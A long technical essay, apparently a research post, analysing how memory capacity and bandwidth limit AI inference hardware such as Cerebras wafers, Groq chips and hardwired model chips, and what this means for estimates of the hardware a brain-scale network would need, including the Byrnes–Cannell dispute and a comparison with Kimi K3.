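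Smaller circuits are unlikely to increase memory capacity soon. Cerebras's three generations of wafer have had 18, 40 and 44 gigabytes of SRAM. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, and Xie, Nanos and Kan report that the cells are no smaller in the most common 3-nanometre process than in the 5-nanometre process Cerebras uses now.

### Fast answers and large batches

SRAM suits single-user text generation much better than it suits the reference network, because generating an answer faster requires reading the weights more often.

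The WSE-3 can perform about 15.6×10¹⁵ operations per second on dense matrices. (Cerebras advertises eight times as many because it assumes the chip can skip seven-eighths of the multiplications.) Its ridge point is therefore about 0.7 operations per byte, compared with 500 for the reference chip. A dense layer with one-byte weights, processing one input at a time, needs two operations per byte, which is enough to keep the WSE-3's arithmetic units fully busy. Fifteen reference chips cost about as much as one WSE-3, but together they would perform only 2.4×10¹⁴ operations per second on the same layer, 1/65 as many.

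The GPUs match the wafer's throughput when they process inputs in batches of 65. With batches of 250 or more, they can perform 6×10¹⁶ operations per second, almost four times as many as the wafer. They also have about 70 times as much memory for attention caches. The WSE-3T can perform twice as many operations per second as the wafer, so GPUs need batches roughly twice as large to match it.

These are peak rates for a model that fits on one wafer. Larger models have to span several wafers, and the links between wafers are too slow to move weights. Cerebras gives each wafer a different set of layers, so only the outputs pass from one wafer to the next. To keep all the wafers busy, the operator needs at least as many groups of requests in progress as there are wafers, and each group's attention cache takes up some of the same scarce SRAM.

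Xie, Shan and Chu calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would need about 20 wafers to handle a context of a million tokens, and about 40, costing over $20 million, to serve 256 requests at once. They expect the new system to run leading models at 4,000 tokens per second for each user, or 250 microseconds per token. The links between 40 wafers in a row would take up at least 80 of those microseconds.

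Long documents are another difficulty. Xie, Nanos and Kan found that almost half of a sample of 432,000 requests from coding agents exceeded 128,000 tokens, which was then the longest context that Cerebras's public service supported.

### Arithmetic inside the memory array

Ordinary DRAM chips contain many blocks, called banks, which together can read far more data than the chip's external wires can carry. Samsung, SK Hynix and the French company UPMEM have put small digital processors beside the banks to use that internal bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* estimates that this provides 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory.

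In 2021 Juan Gómez-Luna and colleagues tested an UPMEM machine with 2,556 processors, each attached to 64 megabytes of DRAM. The machine had about 160 gigabytes of memory in total and 1.7 terabytes per second of bandwidth, enough to read all of its memory about ten times a second. About 600 such machines could hold the reference network and would have more bandwidth than it needs, so this design fits the network much better than SRAM does.

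The banks are too small for brain-like networks to fit easily, though. At one byte per synapse, a 64-megabyte bank holds the outgoing connections of about 55,000 neurons, fewer than lie under one square millimetre of cortex. Even short local axons would often connect to neurons in another bank, and UPMEM's processors can exchange data only through the host computer's CPU. *Challenges and Research Directions* raises a similar objection for language models, because programmers would have to divide them into many small pieces that rarely interact. It also notes that logic made with DRAM manufacturing processes is slow and uses a lot of power, and that the added processors take up space that could hold data.

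Analog designs perform the multiplication in the memory cells. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance. When the chip applies an input as a voltage, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance. Cells in the same column share a wire, so their currents add up, and a converter at the end of the wire turns the sum into a digital number. The chip computes a whole matrix multiplication this way without moving any weights.

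In 2022, Manuel Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM described a chip with 64 such arrays, each with 256 rows and 256 columns, which together hold 4.2 million weights. The reference network would need 24 million of these chips. The true number would be higher because an array, like a dense matrix, uses a cell even where a connection is missing. The converters also take up space and use power, and electrical noise limits the precision of the result. A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a 2023 forum post, expected the field to take another decade to settle on one technology and perhaps a further decade to scale it up. Commercial results since then give little reason to expect it sooner.

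### Memory stacked on logic

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor, so all its data must pass through wires along the processor's edge. Stacking the memory on top of the processor allows vertical wires across the whole face of the chip. The memory and processor are still separate pieces of silicon, so manufacturers can make each with the process that suits it.

*Challenges and Research Directions* prefers this approach to putting processors inside DRAM, at least for data centres. Each processor could work on 16 to 32 gigabytes, about 500 times as much as a processor beside a single DRAM bank could. The simplest version puts the arithmetic in the base layer of an existing HBM stack. The bandwidth stays the same, but shorter wires cut the power to between a third and a half of its previous level. Custom stacks with more vertical wires would also raise the bandwidth.

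Heat is the main obstacle to stacking chips, because a stack has less surface for releasing heat than the same chips laid side by side. The paper suggests running the processor slowly, since generating text needs little arithmetic per byte. Delivering spikes needs even less, so a slow processor under a large memory would suit it well.

Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on a wafer in a future system called CS-6. In *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), the company says that a wafer already fills the largest practical area in two dimensions, so adding substantially more memory requires building upwards. Xie, Nanos and Kan doubt the timetable because nobody has yet bonded a second wafer to a wafer-scale chip.

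#### Stacks of flash memory

The storage company SanDisk has proposed high-bandwidth flash, which is stacked like HBM but uses flash memory, the kind found in phones and solid-state drives. *Challenges and Research Directions* estimates that one stack would hold 512 gigabytes and supply 1.6 terabytes per second. *FLINT* (2026) proposes an accelerator for language models that uses such stacks.

Flash stacks have almost the opposite balance of capacity and bandwidth to SRAM. They can read their whole contents only about three times a second, which is close to what the reference network needs. At eight bytes per synapse, about 1,600 stacks would hold the network. Flash delivers at least 4,096 bytes per read, and an average neuron's synapse list would take up about 9,300 bytes, so little of each read would be wasted if the list were stored in one place. Reading three or four blocks per spike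 would use roughly half of the stacks' bandwidth. With eight stacks per processor, the network would need about 200 processors, compared with 4,000 reference chips.

The neurons' voltages and input buffers would still need DRAM, and moving that data might then become the limit. Learning would be harder because flash cells typically wear out after thousands of writes. A network that rewrote each weight once a second could wear out its memory within hours, so a builder would have to collect the changes in DRAM and write them to flash only occasionally.

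### Weights fixed in the circuit

Engineers can avoid fetching weights altogether by designing a chip for one model. The Canadian start-up Taalas has built the weights of Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B into an 815-square-millimetre chip called HC1. In the company's own tests, the chip generates over 17,000 tokens per second for one user.

HC1 uses a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which Taalas calls aggressive, according to *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026). AI Central reports that this makes the answers worse than those of the same model on a GPU. Users can adjust the model with small sets of extra weights, but a new model requires a new chip. According to Converge Digest's *Taalas Bets on Per-Model Silicon to Cut AI Latency and Power*, Taalas says it can turn a model into a chip in about two months. It planned to put a leading-edge model on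 its second-generation chip this winter. That model would have to span several chips, which is harder than anything Taalas has demonstrated.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed a hardwired version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. Its weights have four bits each, so there are only 16 possible values. Suppose several inputs to a neuron have the same weight, a. Then

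ax₁ + ax₂ + ax₃ = a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

and the circuit can add the inputs first and multiply once. Each artificial neuron in the design has 16 regions, one for each value, and a metal wire carries each of its 2,880 inputs to the right region. The routes of the wires are the only record of the weights.

A factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a photomask, and a full set for an advanced chip costs about $30 million. Liu and colleagues estimate that a straightforward hardwired version of the model would need over 200 different chips and $6 billion worth of masks. In their design, the wires that encode the weights occupy only a few upper layers, so 16 different chips can share the masks for all the other layers. The masks then cost $65 million, and the whole project costs $184 million before production.

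Their figures also give a rough price for hardwiring a brain. Changing the weights on all 16 chips requires new masks that cost $37 million, or $2.3 million per chip. Each chip holds about 7.5 billion weights, so 10¹⁴ weights would need about 13,000 different chips and $31 billion of masks. The density is believable, since Taalas has already fitted 8 billion weights on a chip of similar size. But the masks could only be used to make copies of that one network, and the copies couldn't learn.

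Programmable weights take up more chip space than hardwired ones. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) estimates that its design would need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic with programmable weights, plus circuits to store the weights. The design uses superconducting circuits, so the ratio may differ for ordinary silicon.

### Speed, energy and cost on the same model

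Liu and colleagues measured GPT-OSS 120B on an H100 and through Cerebras's public service, which allows a rough comparison. The evidence for the last two rows of the table is weaker.

| System | Tokens per second for one user | Power | Evidence for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 45 | 1.3 kW | Direct measurement |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 2,940 | 23 kW per wafer | Measurement through the public service |
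| Cerebras WSE-3T | over 4,400 | about 43 kW per wafer | Company's own test |
| Hardwired design | about 1,160 | 6.9 kW | Simulation |

Liu and colleagues say that their design is 5,555 times faster than the H100. They divided the hardwired system's total output for 216 simultaneous users, 249,960 tokens per second, by what appears to be the H100's output for one user. Per user, the design would be about 26 times faster than the H100 and slower than the Cerebras wafer.

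The GPU result is also suspiciously low. The model uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token, or roughly 2.7 gigabytes, and an H100 could read that much over 1,200 times a second. At 45 tokens per second, the GPU used less than 4% of its bandwidth, whereas Chen's single-user tests reached 27% on the same type of GPU. The low baseline also affects the cost comparison. Liu and colleagues calculate that their system produces 12.7 times as many tokens per dollar as a cluster of 10,000 H100s, or 8.6 times as many if the owner replaces the model every year. Those advantages would disappear if batching raised the GPUs' output about 13-fold or 9-fold, respectively, and Recasens and colleagues measured larger gains than that on smaller models.

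Energy use is harder to compare. Dividing power by speed gives 29 joules per token for the H100 and 8 for the WSE-3. But at four bits per weight the model takes up about 60 gigabytes, more than one wafer can hold, so the Cerebras system needs at least two wafers and must draw at least twice the power in the table. Both machines can also serve several users at once, which lowers the energy per token, but these measurements aren't enough to calculate by how much.

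Manufacturers' energy claims need similar care. Cerebras says the new system delivers up to ten times as much output per watt as the old one, a figure that Cerebras (2026) bases on internal benchmarks and projections. Xie, Shan and Chu think that performance per watt improved slightly at best, because the speed and the power both roughly doubled. (They work for SemiAnalysis, whose head praised the system in Cerebras's press release, so they have no obvious reason to be harsh.)

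Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, got 1,833 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B from Cerebras's public demonstration, slightly above the advertised 1,800. HC1 is more than nine times as fast, if Taalas's figure is right. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* compares a cost of about $0.0075 per million tokens for HC1 with Cerebras's price of $0.10, and concludes that HC1 is 13 times cheaper. Some of that gap may be Cerebras's profit, because the HC1 figure is what the chip's maker spends, while the Cerebras figure is what a customer pays.

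### Whether geometry limits bandwidth

Jacob Cannell gave a geometric explanation for his estimated 1000:1 ratio of GPU arithmetic to bandwidth, cited earlier, in a reply to the same 2023 forum post. A chip's arithmetic grows with its area, while the number of wires that can leave it grows with the length of its edge. For a square chip with sides of length s, the operations per byte of external bandwidth grow as s² ÷ s = s. In a three-dimensional machine, arithmetic grows with volume and external bandwidth with surface area, so this ratio also grows with size.

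Cannell concluded that investors had wasted money on start-ups that tried to solve the problem with large amounts of SRAM, and that NVIDIA understood why this didn't work, "at least not yet with SRAM". Another reader asked whether Cerebras was one of those start-ups.

The Cerebras WSE-3 wafer has so little external bandwidth that it can perform about 100,000 operations in the time it takes to bring in one byte. Geometry explains only part of this. Xie, Nanos and Kan calculate that NVIDIA's chips move 130 times as much data through each millimetre of edge. At that density, the wafer's edge could carry almost 20 terabytes per second instead of 0.15, and the wafer would perform about 800 operations for each byte brought in.

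Cerebras can't reach that density because all 84 patterns on the wafer must be identical. If it added link circuits to the patterns at the edge, it would have to add them to the ones in the middle too, where they would waste space and block traffic between cores.

The argument also doesn't apply to memory inside the chip. Each core has its own SRAM, so memory bandwidth grows with area, just as arithmetic throughput does, and the wafer can read more than one byte per operation. SRAM's weakness is that it stores too little per unit area. Cannell's geometric argument is right about external links, but it doesn't explain why SRAM chips had trouble.

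Engineers can still increase the bandwidth at a chip's edge. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplied 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 and supplies 2,048 in its 2026 version, with only twice as many data pins. Stacking chips vertically avoids the edge, because the number of connections grows with the area of the chip's face. A tall stack of processors would meet the same limit again, and its heat would also have to escape through its surface.

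Optical links may help with traffic between chips, because fibres can leave from the face of a chip as well as its edge. Cerebras and Ranovus are developing a wafer of optical circuits to bond onto the processor wafer. The optical wafer would have to work against a very hot surface, with every fibre precisely aligned. NVIDIA's plans are less ambitious and probably nearer to production. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), NVIDIA's roadmap adds optics to the fast links between GPUs in a multi-rack system called Rubin Ultra NVL576.

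### What companies adopted in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA itself turned to SRAM in December 2025. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) reports that the company licensed Groq's technology and hired Groq's founder in a deal worth $20 billion, then unveiled the Groq 3 chip three months later. Cannell's remark about wasted money therefore now looks wrong, at least for Groq's investors.

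NVIDIA sells racks of 256 Groq chips to work alongside its GPUs, not to replace them. In CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data*, NVIDIA's Ian Buck explains that GPUs offer large memory and high total output, while the Groq chips are only for generating tokens with very low latency. In one arrangement, the GPUs handle attention, which needs large caches, and the Groq chips handle the layers between the attention layers. A Groq rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, less than half the memory of one Rubin GPU. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026), this shortage of memory had made large installations of Groq chips alone impractical, because they produced too few tokens per watt.

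OpenAI made a bigger commitment to SRAM in December 2025, when it agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras for delivery between 2026 and 2028. That contract accounts for nearly all of Cerebras's $24.6 billion in outstanding orders, so it is weak evidence of demand from other customers. Amazon and AMD are working with Cerebras on systems in which their chips process the prompt and Cerebras's wafers generate the answer. Like NVIDIA, they are adding SRAM to machines that use HBM.

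Customers' willingness to pay for speed explains much of this. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was meant to run 2.5 times as fast, and SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on it in April 2026. GPUs are getting faster for individual users too. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs had 20 times the output of H100s when each user received 40 tokens per second, and 100 times when each received 120. Large pools of HBM joined by fast links can therefore provide some of the speed that buyers want from SRAM.

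### The supply of memory chips

SRAM does not depend on DRAM factories, which mattered in 2026, when memory became scarce. *Challenges and Research Directions* reports that the prices of all memory and storage surged that year because of unexpected demand. Much of that demand came from AI companies, since one rack of Blackwell GPUs can contain 20 terabytes of HBM. Micron, one of the main DRAM makers, had announced in 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers, which Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* describes as a move towards memory for AI only.

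Before the shortage, HBM was getting more expensive per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary DRAM was getting cheaper by both measures. *Challenges and Research Directions* predicts that this divergence will resume. HBM becomes harder to manufacture as the stacks grow taller, and DRAM chips are improving slowly. The capacity of a single DRAM chip used to quadruple in three to six years, but the quadrupling that began in 2014 will have taken more than ten. Flash capacity still doubles every three years.

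The rise in memory prices also affected Cerebras, because each of its previous systems comes with 6 terabytes of ordinary DRAM for attention caches that don't fit on the wafer. Xie, Nanos and Kan raised their estimate of the system's parts cost from $350,000 to $450,000 because of higher memory prices. If nearly all of the increase came from those 6 terabytes, the price of DRAM rose by about $17 per gigabyte. That would add $1.7 million to the cost of the reference network at one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes, and over $13 million at eight bytes.

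## What bandwidth limits imply for estimates of human-level AI hardware

Forecasters usually state the hardware needed for human-level AI in operations per second. A machine also has to store the network's weights and read them quickly enough, and many forecasters assumed that any computer with enough processing speed could do both. The few who estimated the memory requirement got answers ranging from one gaming card to several hundred data-centre GPUs, mainly because they disagree about how much information a brain stores.

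### Early estimates

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in 1997, Nick Bostrom (1998) forecast only processing speed because he expected computers fast enough to simulate the brain to have enough memory too. He gave two estimates of the speed required. Multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower estimate, 10¹⁴, comes from Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with robot-vision programs that detect edges. Bostrom then noted that computers had always had about one byte of memory for every operation per second. If a synapse carries 100 signals per second and stores about one byte, a computer fast enough to simulate it will have around 100 times the memory needed.

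Both numbers in that argument are out of date. The reference chip has one byte of memory for every 20,000 operations per second it can perform. Neurons fire about once per second on average, not 100 times, so each stored byte needs only about one operation per second. The reference network would therefore fill the memory of 500 chips but use only one-fortieth of a single chip's peak arithmetic rate.

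Bostrom's dates have held up better than his reasoning. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁷ operations per second between 2015 and 2024, and Fugaku, which began running in 2020, performs about 4×10¹⁷. Fugaku also has about 5 petabytes of memory, or 50 bytes for every synapse in the reference network, and can read all of it about 30 times a second. But its designers had to pay for that memory, and the whole programme cost about a billion dollars.

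James Rogers (2001) took the opposite view in *Human-level CPU power crossover date*, on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Jimmy Wales had asked how far faster silicon could make up for a lack of memory bandwidth, and Rogers replied that it couldn't. If a processor can perform 10 operations per second but memory supplies only enough data for 3, the system performs 3. Tripling the processor's speed and raising the memory supply to 4 increases the system's performance only to 4. This rule was named the roofline rule eight years later.

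Rogers thought latency was a worse problem than low bandwidth, and called it "the real killer". He argued that a few fast channels can replace many slow ones if they carry the same total, but a processor that has to wait for each item loses time however much bandwidth the channel has. He described the brain as having billions of slow channels with low latency. That is true of synapses, which apply their weights on the spot, but not of the axons between neurons, where a spike can take 10 milliseconds to arrive. DRAM responds in about a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. Rogers was more accurate in expecting large parallel machines to lose much of their time to delays. NEST does lose time to delays, mostly because its processes wait for the slowest one.

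The day before, on the same list, Yudkowsky (2001) had written in *Human-level software crossover date* that brains and AI systems differ too much for hardware comparisons to be useful. Yudkowsky also suggested that the brain stores many ready-made results because its neurons are too slow to compute them in the few steps available. A faster machine could recalculate some of those results and would need less memory than a count of synapses implies. A year earlier, in a message quoted in *"Singularity Watcher" Website* (2000), Yudkowsky had estimated the requirement at 10¹⁵ operations per second and at least 10¹² bytes of memory. The memory figure is a hundredth of the reference network's weights, and the estimate left out bandwidth.

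Carlsmith's method of modelling the brain's mechanisms gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He deliberately left out memory, so he warns that his figures don't identify actual computers that could match the brain. He also notes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling.

The prices he quotes show why the warning matters. A V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second, so ten of them, for $100,000, would supply his preferred figure of 10¹⁵. But holding the reference network's weights would take 3,125 V100s with 32 gigabytes each, costing $31 million. The ten cards would fall short by a factor of about 300 on memory capacity, but only 11 on bandwidth.

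### The dispute between Byrnes and Cannell

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090, the best gaming card of early 2023, is enough to run human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he means as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann of inventing science and technology. He allows programmers three years to improve the software after the method becomes widely known. Replies that appear to be Cannell's put the requirement at 100 such cards. The two disagree mainly about memory, though they share most of the same views on the neuroscience.

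#### Operations per second

Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes crossing synapses, narrows it to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second, and assumes one operation for each. He considers 10¹⁴ operations per second a very conservative upper limit, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly instead of simulating neurons. By analogy, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, or far more slowly by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes would reduce the estimate by a further factor of perhaps 100 for this reason, but admits that he doesn't justify the number.

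A later addition to the post gives the real example of a 1990 games console. A nearly perfect emulator of it struggled on a PC with 1,000 times the console's clock speed, while rougher emulators had run the same games on PCs with about eight times its speed. The comparison helps separate brain emulation from AI, since someone who only wants to play the games doesn't need a perfect emulator. But the people who wrote the rough emulators understood the console better than anyone understands the brain.

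Cannell also prefers a median of 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, but argues that the RTX 4090 cannot apply its 8.3×10¹³ operations per second to them. The card reaches its highest speeds on dense matrices, and running only one brain rules out batching, so each operation needs about one byte from memory. The brain would therefore need 10¹⁴ bytes per second. Each card supplies 10¹², so Cannell estimates that running the brain would take 100 cards.

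#### How much a brain stores

Byrnes argues that the computer needs to store a person's knowledge, not a separate number for every synapse. He estimates that about 10% of the cortex mainly stores knowledge that large language models of 2022 also contained, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities. He guesses that GPT-3, the best known of these models, could be compressed from 700 gigabytes to 100 with little loss, and that it contained 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. That implies 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 gigabytes for all of it. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes, which Byrnes thinks is, if anything, too high.

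Ten gigabytes spread over 10¹⁴ synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests several reasons for such a low figure. A synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so one fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Patches of the visual cortex can't share weights. Groups of about ten neighbouring synapses may also act as one connection. These explanations are plausible, but no one has measured how large any of these effects is.

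One commenter objected that the estimate assumes its conclusion by treating what a language model stores as sufficient for human-level language, when the amount of storage needed for human-level ability is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes replied by asking what the missing hundreds of gigabytes would contain, since models for speech, images and robot control each fit into less than one gigabyte. But a system that combined all these skills and kept learning might need more storage than the separate models need in total.

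#### How often the computer must read it

An RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes has no tight argument that this is enough for thinking at human speed, but he considers it very likely. He also thinks most memories are dormant at any moment. In his example, Alice asks Bob whether a painting reminds him of anything, and Bob can't think what she means until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him at school. If Bob's brain searched all its memories several times a second, it would have found the drawing without the hint.

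The example shows that the brain doesn't compare each new sight with everything it knows. It is weaker evidence about memory traffic, because a search can read a lot of stored data and still miss the right item. Recent mixture-of-experts language models support Byrnes more directly, since they read only a small part of their weights for each token.

#### Whether compression costs computation

Cannell accepts that the brain's information might fit into far fewer than 10¹⁴ bytes, but considers this irrelevant because a circuit that runs efficiently is never also compact. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in its weights, but the computer has to use every weight to find the colour of a single point. A tree or lookup table takes much more space but finds the colour in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain's language areas and a language model compute largely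 the same thing, the brain with a large, sparse network and the model with a small, dense one.

Byrnes tested whether the brain's extra synapses save computation by comparing its operation count with GPT-3's. He estimated that running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes 3×10¹¹ operations. If the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, a tenth of it would use 3×10¹² in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. That is ten times GPT-3's figure, but the brain should use fewer operations than GPT-3 if its extra synapses save computation. Cannell replied that GPT-3's figure should be nearer 8×10¹¹, and that the brain's would be 3×10¹¹ if the cortex performs only 10¹³ operations per second. The result depends on an average firing rate that is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so the comparison can't show whether the extra synapses save computation.

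"Never" is too strong. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 compresses them, and in the best of Chen's tests on the L4 it made text generation more than three times as fast. Convolutional networks share weights across an image without doing extra arithmetic. But the first method shrinks a network only by a factor of four, and the second works only for certain kinds of data. Byrnes's estimate requires a factor of 10,000 across the whole cortex, and nobody has shown that compression on that scale leaves the number of operations unchanged.

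#### Learning and spare capacity

Cannell's better argument is about learning. He estimates that the language areas of a human brain perform 10²¹ to 10²² operations as a person grows up, compared with 3×10²³ for training GPT-3, and that they learn from almost a thousand times less text. Cannell attributes this to the brain's size, since a larger network can learn more from each example. The brain has plenty of synapses but little experience to learn from, whereas AI companies have plenty of text but limited memory.

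Byrnes called this argument coherent but thought it mostly wrong, and pointed out that his post was about running an AI, not training one. That distinction only partly supports his reply, because he also believes that human-level AI must keep learning while in use. In June 2024 he added a correction that partly accepts the argument. He wrote that a learning system may need far more capacity than its useful knowledge takes up, because it has to track a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case the evidence starts to favour one. He guessed that fewer than 1% of the spikes crossing synapses relate to those hypotheses.

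Even 1% of 10¹⁴ events per second, at one byte each, comes to 10¹² bytes per second, which is the entire bandwidth of one gaming card. At the bottom of Byrnes's range for spikes, it would be a tenth of that, which is within the card's limit. But the hypotheses would also have to be stored, and if they took up roughly one byte per synapse, they would not fit in a gaming PC.

#### The correction to 100 gigabytes

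The same update raised Byrnes's upper limit for stored information from 10 gigabytes to 100. A commenter had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculated that the text alone might take 3 gigabytes after compression, and possibly much more, so he no longer felt confident in the 10-gigabyte limit. He kept his 75% figure and said the change made little difference because his other guesses left enough margin.

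The change matters more than that if the true figure is near the new limit. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding 100 gigabytes takes five cards, and reading it all 100 times a second takes ten. A single PC could keep most of the information in its slower main memory and copy it to the card when needed, which would work if most memories are dormant. This arrangement was optional in Byrnes's argument, but the correction makes it necessary. The change makes little difference to a data centre, since one reference chip could hold 100 gigabytes and read it 80 times a second.

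#### What 100 cards can hold

Cannell's estimate also leaves out memory capacity. The 100 gaming cards it proposes have a combined 2.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold 2.4% of the reference network. Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated that 48 data-centre GPUs could supply the arithmetic for a brain but hold only about 5% of its 68 terabytes of weights. The engineer concluded that memory was the bottleneck and proposed 960 GPUs, at a cost of $24 million.

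| | Byrnes, 2023 | Byrnes's 2024 limit | Cannell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes stored | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes read per second | 10¹² | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 4090s to hold them | 1 | 5 | 4,167 |
| RTX 4090s to read them | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Reference chips to hold them | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| Reference chips to read them | 1 | 2 | 13 |

The 2024 column keeps Byrnes's rate of 100 full reads per second, which may be far more than necessary if most memories are dormant.

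If Byrnes is right about storage, bandwidth is a minor problem. If Cannell is right, the builder needs over 4,000 cards to hold the weights, and those cards provide 42 times the necessary bandwidth. Cannell's figure of 100 cards is therefore too low for running one copy. It is closer to what each extra copy would require on a machine that already holds the weights, provided that the copies can share them.

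Bandwidth would become the tighter limit if synapses needed constant updating. The researcher David Dalrymple argues for about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, because learning may depend on about ten chemical and electrical variables that change 100 times a second. At one byte per variable, reading and writing them would create 2×10¹⁷ bytes of traffic per second. Handling that traffic would take 25,000 reference chips, although 5,000 could hold the data and 25 running at peak speed could do the arithmetic. If the variables change predictably between spikes, calculating them only when a spike arrives could avoid much of this traffic.

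### A leading model of 2026 beside the reference network

Current AI systems allow a check on these arguments that was not possible in early 2023. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the best model whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial learning from text. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, the same as K3. The newer model replaces part of the attention mechanism with one that uses fewer computing resources, so its speeds may differ slightly from those measured on K3.

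#### Bytes per token

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, lists 93 layers, 92 of which have 896 experts each, and every token uses 16 experts in each of those 92 layers. Only these experts store their weights in four bits. Each token therefore requires reading much more than 52 gigabytes, which would be the total if all 104 billion weights it uses took up half a byte each. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the parts that don't use the four-bit format, which include attention, the output layer and two "shared experts" that every token uses.

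The layer sizes in *GC-MoE K3* (2026) make it possible to calculate the total:

1. An expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or 33 million weights.
2. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers come to 48.6 billion weights. With the small scaling factors that go with the four-bit format, they take up 26 gigabytes.
3. The other 55 billion active weights take two bytes each, or about 111 gigabytes.

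The total is about 137 gigabytes per token. The size of the downloadable files, which Hyperstack measured at 1,561 gigabytes, supports the two-byte figure. All the experts account for about 1,446 gigabytes of that, which leaves 114 gigabytes for some 57 billion other weights, or about two bytes each.

#### Speed and hardware

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the open-source program vLLM generates 118 tokens per second for one user on 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs, which have the same bandwidth as the reference chip. At that speed, K3 reads about 16 terabytes of weights per second.

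| | Kimi K3, one user | Reference network, event-driven | Reference network, clock-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.8×10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes stored | 1.6×10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes read per second | 1.6×10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Reads per second of an average byte | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 2.5×10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 2×10¹⁶ |
| Reference chips to hold the weights | 8 | 500 | 500 |
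| Reference chips to supply the bandwidth | 2 | 13 | 1,250 |

K3 stores 1/36 as many weights as the reference network. It reads each byte, on average, ten times as often as the event-driven version, but still less often than the reference chip's limit of 40 times per second. For a single user, memory capacity is therefore a tighter limit than bandwidth for K3 as well. Eight reference chips would hold the weights with almost no room left for attention caches. CoreWeave runs each copy on at least eight GB300s, which have more memory than the reference chip, and fits up to nine copies in a rack of 72.

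Bandwidth also explains only part of K3's speed. The 16 GPUs in vLLM's test can together read 137 gigabytes of weights in about 1.1 milliseconds, but each token took 8.5 milliseconds. Some of the GPUs may have been processing prompts, as half do in one of NVIDIA's published 16-GPU setups for K3. If half were, reading the weights would still take only a quarter of the time. The rest, about 70 to 80 microseconds for each of the 93 layers, presumably goes to starting operations and exchanging results between chips. Speculative decoding raised the speed to 370 tokens per second.

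Slow links between GPUs can reduce speed much further. Lambda split K3 between two eight-GPU machines joined by an ordinary data-centre network and served 32 requests at once. Each user received 9.3 tokens per second, with 103 milliseconds between tokens. Reading every weight in the model, one machine after the other, would take 24 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth accounts for at most a quarter of the delay. Lambda's GPUs were also processing long prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining delay the network caused. CoreWeave avoids slow links by keeping all the GPUs for one copy of the model on the same set of fast links.

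K3's design partly supports both sides of the dispute. It reads about 9% of its stored bytes for each token, so most of its knowledge is unused at any moment, as Byrnes expected of a brain. But Moonshot AI chose to store 27 weights for every one that a token uses, trading memory for computation as Cannell describes. The company credits its new architecture, including this greater sparsity, with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor.

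#### What its abilities show

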